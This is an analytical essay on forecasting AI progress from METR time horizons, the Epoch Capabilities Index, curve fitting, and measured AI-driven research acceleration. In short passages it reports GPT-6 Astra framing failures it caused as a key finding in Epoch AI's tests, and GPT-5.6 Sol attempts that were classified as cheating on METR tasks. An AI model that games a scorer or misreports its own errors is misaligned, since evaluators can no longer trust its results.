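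A few tasks can also change the result substantially. About 15% of the tasks in the suite are public, and removing them cuts Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop comes from a handful of research-engineering tasks on which the model did exceptionally well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and Barry thinks the scores are probably genuine. For most other models, removing the public tasks changes the horizon by 5 to 10%.

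Barry was least sure about the human times. He estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. These errors don't cancel out among the longest tasks, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose times are too long. To estimate the effect, he added artificial noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The result suggests that Opus 4.6's horizon should be 25 to 40% lower. He warns against relying too heavily on this correction, because it is itself an extrapolation beyond the data.

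*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, estimates how uncertainty in human task times affects the doubling time. It also accounts for people who attempted a task and failed. METR's averages leave them out, which makes hard tasks look quicker than they are, and including them raises horizons by 28 to 47%. This correction is about as large as Barry's but in the opposite direction, so METR's published levels may be closer to the truth than either correction alone would suggest.

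The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried, even though a consistent error in human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. On a logarithmic scale, an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it would shift a forecast date by about four months at the faster pace and eight at the slower one.

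An error can change the slope of the trend only if it varies with task length, and the post describes one such possible error that it couldn't test. METR may have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks. If so, the recorded times for long tasks are too short relative to those for short tasks, and horizons have grown faster than METR reports. If the error rose from nothing for tasks at GPT-4's horizon to a factor of two for tasks at Opus 4.6's, horizons would have doubled one more time between the two models, and the doubling time would be about 12% shorter.

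The finding that doubling times are robust is also limited, because the reanalysis varied only the human times for a given set of tasks. When METR revised the tasks themselves, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell by about 20%. Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. METR's confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions because they account for this uncertainty.

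Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, questioned the assumption in METR's formula that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. They estimated each task's difficulty from how all 26 systems performed on it, then plotted difficulty against human time. Difficulty rose in close to a straight line over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a 20-minute task was hardly more difficult for these systems than a 3-minute one.

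A model whose horizon rises from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both horizons grew tenfold. To test their version, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted it to four fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest. Their version scored better than the best version of METR's formula on all twelve measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for the strongest systems the two methods give almost the same results.

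This could explain part of the acceleration since 2024, because the record horizon crossed the flat stretch then. From GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it rose twelvefold in nine months, doubling about every two and a half months. But over the following year it rose another twelvefold, from one hour to 12 hours, well beyond the flat stretch. It doubled about every 3.3 months in that year, which is slower than before but still about twice as fast as the seven-month trend.

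Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and point out that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons. When they skipped the conversion to human time and plotted each system's estimated ability, suitably rescaled, the result was almost identical to METR's series. METR's line may therefore be a better measure of overall ability on these tasks than of literal minutes. The straight-line relationship may not continue for tasks of 100 or 1,000 hours, and another flat stretch among them would make horizons rise sharply without a matching gain in ability.

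### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI calculates the ECI from the scores of many models on many benchmarks, without using human completion times. It looks for the one number per model that best accounts for those scores. A single benchmark can't provide a long series, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100%. An index can link an old benchmark to a new one if enough models have scores on overlapping sets of benchmarks.

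Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, sets out the formula. A model with capability C, taking a benchmark of difficulty D, should score

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where α describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. With α = 1, a model that scores 88% is two units above the benchmark's difficulty and one that scores 27% is one unit below it, so the models are three units apart. Epoch AI's procedure finds the values of C, D and α that together fit the whole collection of scores best.

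Only the difference between C and D appears in the formula. If we add 100 to every model's capability and 100 to every benchmark's difficulty, all the predicted scores stay the same, so the data don't determine where zero is. The predicted scores also stay the same if we multiply every C and D by ten and divide every α by ten, so the size of a unit is arbitrary too. Epoch AI has to fix both by convention. It originally gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7, then changed the convention and gave it 150. Ratios of ECI scores are therefore meaningless, just as the year 2000 is not twice as late as the year 1000.

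Differences between scores mean more, but they depend on the assumed curve. The logistic formula makes a rise from 27% to 50% equal to one unit, and other curves can fit the scores about as well. Lewis thinks this is a fairly minor problem for the broad trend. He is more concerned that people design benchmarks to separate the models of their own time. If new benchmarks cover increasingly narrow ranges of ability, the index could rise steadily while real progress slows, and increasingly wide ranges could hide an acceleration. Epoch AI's procedure can distinguish these cases only by assuming that scores on every benchmark follow a curve of the same basic shape.

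Plotted against release dates, the ECI of the best models has risen in a roughly straight line, with a faster stretch since 2024. It looks much calmer than the time horizon, which curves steeply upwards on an ordinary chart. Lewis argues that the two charts are essentially the same picture with different vertical axes. The formulas show why. METR's curve can also be written as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

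which is the ECI formula with the logarithm of the horizon as the model's capability and the logarithm of task length as the difficulty. A score that gains a fixed number of points each year therefore corresponds to a horizon that grows by a fixed factor each year. Someone who shows the ECI as evidence of steady progress and someone who shows time horizons as evidence of explosive progress may be describing the same improvement.

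Both series show a faster pace since 2024, but they could share a measurement fault, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration in three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, and developers have explicitly worked on them. Progress on another test, WeirdML V2, did not speed up similarly, though Epoch AI had too little early data on it to rule out a change.

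METR estimates that progress on Anthropic's own version of the index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Outsiders can't easily check the reasons, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

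### "Thousands of times more capable"

Time horizons have a natural zero, so one can be twice as long as another, but a model with twice the horizon is not necessarily twice as capable. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) treat a ratio of horizons as a ratio of capability in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, where they argue that society underestimates exponential change. They extend METR's 80% horizon at one doubling every seven months and conclude that by 2030 AI will be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 and 200 times more capable than GPT-5.

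Their arithmetic is correct. A factor of 5,000 is 12.3 doublings, which take a little over seven years from GPT-4's release in March 2023. But that factor applies only to the length of the tasks, and METR's own formula gives quite different multiples for the same improvement. If β is 0.6 for both models, a horizon 5,000 times longer multiplies the odds of success on any given task by 5,000^0.6, or about 170. On a task that GPT-4 completed half the time, the later model would succeed 99.4% of the time, about twice as often.

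| Measure of the same improvement | Later model compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Length of task at a fixed success rate | 5,000 times |
| Odds of success on a fixed task | about 170 times |
| Success rate on a task GPT-4 completes half the time | 2 times |

None of the three is the true increase in capability. For example, Lewis notes that if capability were proportional to the time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than everything from the beginning of AI to Opus 4.5. In METR's figures, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, had one about 6 hours 40 minutes longer.

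O'Neill and colleagues add that it remains to be seen whether the trend applies to real-world tasks, but this caveat doesn't clarify what "times more capable" means even for the tasks METR tested. Read as a forecast of horizons, their claim may prove too cautious. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is 40 hours, it is already nearly 700 times GPT-4's, and at a doubling every 3.6 months the ratio would reach 5,000 around September 2027.

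## Deciding whether the curve will stay exponential

A forecaster who extends METR's time horizon at a fixed doubling time assumes that growth will stay exponential. Growth could instead slow as it nears a ceiling, or each doubling could take less time than the last. All three kinds of curve can closely fit the same past measurements and still differ by a factor of hundreds three years later, so the forecaster needs more than a good fit to justify choosing one.

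### Three curves and when they separate

The curves differ in how the speed of growth depends on the current size, y.

| Curve | Speed of growth | Size at time t |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | r × y | y₀ × e^(rt) |
| Logistic | r × y × (1 − y/K) | K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))) |
| Hyperbolic | a × y² | 1 / (a × (s − t)) |

Here r and a set the pace. K is the ceiling of the logistic curve, or S-curve, which reaches half of K at date m. Its yearly gains grow until m, the inflection point, and shrink afterwards. The hyperbola would become infinite at date s. Each doubling takes half the time remaining until s, and so half as long as the doubling before it. No real quantity becomes infinite, so growth has to follow some other curve before s.

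Early on, a logistic curve is almost identical to an exponential. If E is the exponential that it follows at the start, the logistic value is

L = E / (1 + E/K)

so the exponential is larger by a factor of 1 + E/K.

| Exponential value divided by ceiling | Exponential divided by logistic | Growth rate of the logistic, compared with its start |
|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 1.06 | 94% |
| 1/4 | 1.25 | 80% |
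| 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 5 | 20% |
| 16 | 17 | 6% |

An exponential and a logistic curve with the same early growth differ by a factor of two only once the exponential reaches the logistic's ceiling. METR's confidence intervals often extend a factor of two either way, so one measurement taken before that point isn't enough to tell the curves apart.

A series of readings contains more information, but the ceiling it implies is very unstable. Rewriting the formula above as 1/L = 1/E + 1/K shows that three equally spaced readings are enough to calculate K. Suppose a quantity measures 1 in the first year and 4 in the second. If growth is exponential, it will measure 16 in the third.

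| Reading in the third year | Ceiling it implies |
|---|---|
| 16 | none |
| 15.5 | 280 |
| 15 | 136 |
| 14 | 64 |
| 13 | 40 |

The readings of 14 and 15.5 are about 10% apart, yet the ceilings they imply differ more than fourfold.

Epidemiologists also have trouble predicting turning points. In *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) fitted a model of infection and lockdown to Covid-19 data from Spain. Although new infections were already slowing, they couldn't infer when the peak would come or whether the lockdown was strong enough to produce one. The problem remained with error-free artificial data, and larger datasets did not necessarily help. Forecasts were reliable for a short time ahead, after which the possible paths spread out very quickly. They concluded that forecasters can confidently give only the probabilities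 of different outcomes.

A logistic curve is much easier to fit when the ceiling is known. The share of firms using AI can't exceed 100%, but the time horizon has no such limit.

### A forecast that growth would level off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. Using METR's original results, they fitted a single logistic curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (released in November 2025). The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, whereas METR had reported that a logistic fit put it far in the future.

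They also proposed a model with two components:

h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r)

Here h is the time horizon and b is the ability of the base model, which developers improved mainly by adding data and parameters. The term r is the quality of the model's reasoning, meaning the gain from training it to work through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI introduced such training with o1-preview in September 2024, and r is zero for models without it. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each component contributes. Ge and colleagues multiply the components because reasoning helps little without a strong base model. If b and r both follow logistic curves over time, one can drive growth as the other levels off, and h can look exponential for years.

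In Ge and colleagues' fit, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning would pass its own on 6 June 2026. Their combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. They compared the curves by mean squared error. METR records horizons in minutes, so the square root of the mean squared error is a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
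|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two components, both logistic | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two components, both flexible (splines) | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two components, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

This comparison favours curves that match the newest models. An error of 10% on a horizon of 150 minutes adds 225 to the sum of squares, while an error of 50% on GPT-4's horizon of a few minutes adds less than 10. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which gives every doubling the same weight. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair for this reason. Their component model also has more parameters than METR's line, and they tested all the curves on the data used to fit them. They describe the plateau as a plausible alternative and do not claim to offer a rigorous forecast.

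METR rejects logistic fits in general because it has seen no slowdown in the growth of the time horizon. It adds that when all the data come from the left side of a logistic curve, small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes". That objection is weaker if the inflection point has already passed, as Ge and colleagues found, because the data then include part of the bend. Results from later models can show whether the bend was real.

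A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's original readings as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The single logistic curve must therefore have been at about 1 hour 40 minutes at its inflection point in June, with a ceiling near 3 hours 20 minutes. METR had added Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about five hours, above that ceiling, in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint. The preprint's list of models stops just before Claude Opus 4.5.

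METR's change of tasks in January 2026 complicates the check because it lengthened GPT-5's measured horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives a little over 5 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, so even the low end is slightly above the adjusted ceiling. The interval for Claude Mythos Preview starts at 8.5 hours. Both intervals are above the ceiling, so the single logistic curve has failed.

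The component model allowed more growth. It follows METR's trend of a doubling every seven months until July 2026, which would take GPT-5's time horizon from the original estimate of 2 hours 17 minutes to about 7 hours, or 10 on the revised tasks. Reasoning would then be about halfway to its ceiling and base ability close to its ceiling, so the horizon could double roughly once more, to about 20 hours. In May, METR estimated that Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and by November METR was reporting horizons of about a working week. The change of tasks makes the comparison rough, but there is no sign of the plateau so far, and growth has been faster than the seven-month trend.

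### S-curves that add up to an exponential

Ge and colleagues' account of the past doesn't depend on their forecast. Many technologies grow through a series of innovations that each level off. Suppose each new method multiplies capability by ten over its lifetime, which is 3.3 doublings. Capability then doubles every 7.2 months on average if a new method arrives every two years, or every 3.6 months if one arrives every year. On a logarithmic chart, this growth looks like a staircase, but when the steps overlap enough, it is hard to distinguish from a straight line.

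An exponential can outlast every method that contributes to it, so a forecaster shouldn't predict a stall just because the current method is running out. But the forecaster can't tell from this argument when the next method will arrive. If the gap in the example is three years, the average doubling time rises to 10.8 months, and there is hardly any growth for part of that time.

Ge and colleagues prove a result about what happens when the supply of new methods ends. They multiply k logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. Before the first of these points, the product grows in proportion to e^(kx), where x is time. After the last, it stays near its ceiling. In between, it is roughly

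e^(−(α/2) × (k − x/α)²)

where α is the spacing. The growth rate of this expression is k − x/α, so it falls by one each time a component levels off. All k components are growing from the start in this model and none joins later. Growth therefore slows throughout the middle period, even though the total keeps rising quickly. A steady exponential needs new components to replace the old ones.

Chipmakers had a schedule and strong competition pushing them toward the next innovation, but clock speeds still stopped rising in the mid-2000s. Language models have had only a few large steps, such as the growth in model size and data before 2023 and training models to reason since 2024. The average gap between so few steps is a weak basis for predicting when the next will come.

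*METR Time Horizons* applies this reasoning to the faster growth since 2024, which it attributes to the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task). Reinforcement learning started with a small share of total training compute, so developers could increase it much faster than their overall budgets. They can't do that once it makes up a large share, so the post predicts that slower growth will return in 2026 or 2027. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026 amounts to tenfold growth a year, the pace the post had described as temporary. The slowdown has not come yet, but the predicted period runs through the end of 2027.

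### Growth that speeds itself up

Superexponential growth covers a range of curves, of which the hyperbola is one of the steeper ones. In general, the speed of growth is

a × y^(1 + ε)

and each doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before. With ε = 0 the curve is exponential, and with ε = 1 it is the hyperbola. With ε = 0.15, each doubling is about 10% shorter than the last, and all future doublings together would fit into ten times the length of the next one.

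One argument for faster-than-exponential growth rests on how the time horizon is defined. A model that could do any task a person can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. An exponential never reaches infinity, so the horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially at some point before such a model existed, even if underlying ability improved at a steady rate.

The other argument is that AI speeds up AI research. Better models help researchers to find better algorithms, which lead to better models. Let S be the efficiency of the algorithms and R the amount of research effort. A standard model from the economics of growth gives the speed of improvement as

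c × R^λ × S^(1 − β)

where c is a constant. The parameter β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find as S rises, and λ is usually below 1 because researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, R grows in proportion to S and the speed becomes c × S^(1 + λ − β). Growth is superexponential if λ is greater than β, exponential if they are equal, and slower than exponential if λ is smaller. If experiments on those chips matter as much as research labour, λ/2 takes the place of λ and the condition is harder to meet. In a July 2026 note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham consider whether the feedback could be strong enough for the acceleration to sustain itself.

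The time horizon data don't settle whether growth is exponential or faster than exponential. With data up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola. Growth has sped up since then, with average doubling times of about 7.3 months up to GPT-4 and 4.5 months from there to Claude Opus 4.6. A curve in which each doubling takes 6.5% less time than the one before matches those averages, but so does an exponential whose rate changed once, around 2024.

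A constant doubling time and a shrinking one lead to very different forecasts. If every doubling takes 3.6 months, the horizon doubles ten times in three years. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 6.5% less time than the one before, the horizon doubles between 15 and 16 times and ends up about 50 times longer than it would at the constant rate. The formula with shrinking doubling times also gives an infinite horizon in 2031.

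One superexponential forecast has already proved too steep. The curve in AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, had the 80% horizon reaching four hours by the end of 2025. In August 2025, a commenter in tdo's thread compared that with GPT-5's 25 minutes and doubted that any model would close the gap within the year. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. Growth had sped up since 2024, but by much less than the curve required.

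### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

The most direct evidence of feedback comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR staff worked at the company from August to October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results, which compare progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

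| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment, for well-specified tasks | about 2 times; METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |
| Anthropic's version of the ECI | 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Same index, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Same analysis, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

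METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of this because of Anthropic's redactions, which it said were meant to keep confidential information from other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but it writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full version might not settle the question.

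The choice of curve depends partly on whether the index rose in one jump or has been climbing more steeply throughout. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no other change in the rate. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out, because adding them raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. Even so, one change of slope gives only two straight lines, and the slope would have to steepen again to show that growth is superexponential.

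Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a twofold speed-up implies a far larger effect on the researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Overall progress comes from training compute and algorithms, so if it becomes twice as fast while compute grows as before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and growth in compute for experiments has not sped up, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in algorithms.

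We can use the growth rates from Genewein and colleagues, 3.75-fold a year for compute and threefold for algorithms, to see how much depends on the starting estimate.

| Speed-up of total progress | Speed-up of algorithms | Speed-up of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.5 times |
| 2 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 3 times | 5.4 times | 29 times |

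Cotra allows for uncertainty about the cause and takes a speed-up of two to three times for algorithms, which gives four to nine times for labour. She raises this to about ten times because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to keep up the new pace. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times. METR's own range for total progress translates into anything from about three to 29 times, which makes the agreement between these figures less impressive.

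METR has also found reasons to distrust people's reports of their own productivity. In a survey of people who use AI at work, METR (2026) found that the median participant reported 1.4 to 2 times as much value and three times the speed, and gave tentative reasons to think these answers were too high. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey gave little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and such questions are hard to answer accurately.

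Experiments have also become harder to run. When METR (2026) repeated its study of software developers, more of them refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Their absence probably made the measured speed-up too low. Developers who ran several agents at once also couldn't reliably say how long each task had taken.

Counts of output can rise faster than productivity. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and the other half can't be shortened, making coding instant would only double the amount of research.

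### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, before June 2026, the AI agents its researchers used ran for fewer total hours than people in the research organisation worked. By mid-August, there were 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. Researchers were running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although they also had much more compute. The agents' success rate rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

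OpenAI believes that agents are meaningfully accelerating its research, but expects overall progress to lag behind these figures. As agents take over more of the work, the tasks they can't do fill more of the researchers' time and limit the pace. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what agents did. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that between June and October the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete grew much more slowly than extrapolated benchmark trends.

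Planning is difficult for AI partly because choosing a research direction has no quick, automatic score to train on. METR's November update included tasks of this kind, such as designing new evaluations, and METR staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Continued slow progress in judgment could hold back the feedback loop even while coding ability grows exponentially.

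Google DeepMind's figures are the best evidence against a strong feedback effect so far. In October 2026 the company reported that its internal capability index had risen steadily, with no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment. Yet the share of code changes with about 75% AI involvement rose from nearly 44% in April to 91% in September, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

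In an interview published on 29 November, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. His claim is hard to reconcile with the October report. He may have been referring to later work, or to the pace of launches, since Google released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks. A company can release models more often without improving them faster. AI may also have helped keep progress at its old rate as new ideas became harder to find, which would make it a major factor without causing any acceleration. An executive's remark is weaker evidence than a measured trend, but the October figures cover only a few months of heavy AI use, and any effect on finished models would take time to appear.

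### Evidence for changing curves

One disappointing model is a poor reason to switch from an exponential to a logistic curve, because releases are irregular and measurements are noisy. Shrinking gains on a saturated benchmark are also weak evidence, since they may reflect the limits of the test rather than of the models. A longer doubling time over several releases, on tasks that still separate the best models, would be much stronger evidence. The case for a plateau would be stronger still if no new method was producing similar gains and the source of recent growth was visibly running out, for instance because reinforcement learning already used most of the training compute.

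Even a clear slowdown would be ambiguous for a while. If the horizon's doubling time rose from 3.6 months to 7.2, the horizon might be returning to its pre-2024 pace or might be halfway to a ceiling. Over the next 14 months, it would grow fourfold in the first case and less than twofold in the second.

Superexponential growth would take just as long to confirm. If each doubling takes 6.5% less time than the last, the curve will be only twice as high by mid-2028 as it would be with a constant doubling time of 3.6 months. Until then, forecasters can learn more by checking whether AI companies' rates of progress keep rising after adjusting for growth in compute. A steeper rise in Google DeepMind's index without a matching rise in compute would be especially informative, because that index stayed on trend while AI took over most of the coding.

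## Checking a benchmark trend against real work

A line fitted to METR's time horizons shows how quickly models improve on METR's tasks. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expressed its results in human working time because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in the real world. Hours are easier to interpret than percentages, but an hour of benchmark work may not match an hour of someone's job.

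Models may have a shorter horizon in real work than on the benchmark, or their horizon may grow more slowly there. Suppose the horizon at work is shorter by a constant factor r and both horizons double every T months. A forecast taken from the benchmark then comes true late by

delay = T × log₂ r

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 4 means a delay of about 7 months, and a factor of 33 means 18 months. If the factor stays constant, so does the delay, however far ahead the forecast goes. If growth is slower at work than on the benchmark, the delay keeps getting longer. For example, if the doubling time is 3.6 months on the benchmark and 7 months at work, r becomes 29 times larger in three years.

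### How benchmark tasks differ from jobs

A benchmark task comes with written instructions that contain nearly everything needed to complete it. METR recommends thinking of its two-hour tasks as work that a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project may need much less time. If that person would take 30 minutes, a model with a two-hour horizon can replace only half an hour of their work. This difference mainly affects the level of the trend, but it also makes the trend too steep if longer jobs depend more on knowledge that nobody has written down.

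Benchmark tasks are also self-contained. Nobody else edits the same files, no customer changes the request halfway through, and a mistake does no harm outside the test. A model that works well alone may therefore do worse in a team. If longer jobs involve more people, the gap between benchmark and real-world performance again grows with task length.

Automatic scoring causes a different problem, because a program can check only what its author thought to test. METR (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet real issues from open-source software projects. The model's code passed the maintainers' own tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR then reviewed 15 of the model's submissions by hand and found none that a maintainer could accept unchanged. The model is old, so the result is weak evidence about current ability, but it shows how far a test score can differ from a reviewer's judgment.

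Scoring rules can also change a horizon directly. In June 2026, METR's estimate of the 50% horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored attempts that it classified as cheating. The estimate was 11.3 hours if they counted as failures, as an employer would likely count them, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

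Automatic scoring can also make the trend too steep, because developers can train models on any task that a program can score. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found in programming and mathematics may not extend to work that is harder to check.

### METR's experiment with software developers

In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers, who worked on 246 tasks in large open-source projects that they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI tools. The developers expected AI to shorten their work by 24% and afterwards believed it had shortened it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI.

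Many of the developers in the trial used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of about an hour on METR's benchmark. The two results are compatible because the benchmark compares a model working alone with a person new to the project, whereas the trial measured whether the model helped people who knew the code and had high standards for it. A developer can lose more time writing instructions and correcting the output than the model saves.

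METR later repeated the study with newer tools. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that these tools speed developers up materially, but that the trial can no longer reliably measure by how much. The trial became less reliable because some developers refused to take part, some ran several agents at once, and others withheld tasks that they expected AI to speed up. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's work and makes no difference to the rest, saving a quarter of the total time. If the developer withholds every task that AI would speed up, the trial will show no saving.

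The 19% slowdown therefore describes early-2025 tools and is not evidence about current ones. The change from a slowdown to a speed-up suggests that the tools were becoming more useful at work as benchmark results improved, but without a reliable second measurement, nobody can calculate a growth rate.

### Tasks that OpenAI and Google delegate to agents

In a September 2026 report, OpenAI studied the tasks its own researchers give to AI agents. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long they would probably have taken a person. It excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may have removed some of the open-ended work that is hardest to judge.

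The hours in OpenAI's results are estimates of how long the tasks would take a human. Fortune (2026) mistakenly described one group as tasks that took agents between four and eight hours.

OpenAI's November report, which used an updated method, gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention. The first three columns below show the results as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The last column applies METR's formula to a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, roughly the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra, assuming the same slope as for Claude Opus 4.6 (β = 0.6).

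| Estimated human time | Success in March | Success in October | Prediction from a 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 83% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 76% |

Agents did far worse on OpenAI's tasks than one would expect from the benchmark, although their success rate on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months. Results also varied widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

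OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate. For example, if researchers at first delegated only serving-code tasks, and later delegated two monitoring tasks for every three serving-code tasks, average success would rise from 25% to 47% with no improvement in the models. A shift that large is unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the increase.

Agents with a low rate of unassisted success can still be useful, since a researcher may need to correct an agent only once during a task that would have taken a whole day. OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of the team's staff, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Researchers still criticised the agents' judgment and complained about "AI slop".

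In Google DeepMind's October figure, about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, so at most about 12% were fully unassisted. This figure is harder to compare with a benchmark because a change that needed a few corrections counts the same as one that a person largely wrote, and the figure alone doesn't show how success varies with task length.

### Work that needs judgment

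Epoch AI tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. The models had to gather context and use tools, as employees do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, in which six models attempted five categories of work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting an average of 65% of the requirements.

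Epoch AI would have rejected the models' work on every task, or sent it back for revision, if an employee had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a chart too cluttered to communicate much. The models did better on coding and data analysis.

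In the next round, Epoch AI tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard, even though the first two lead the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

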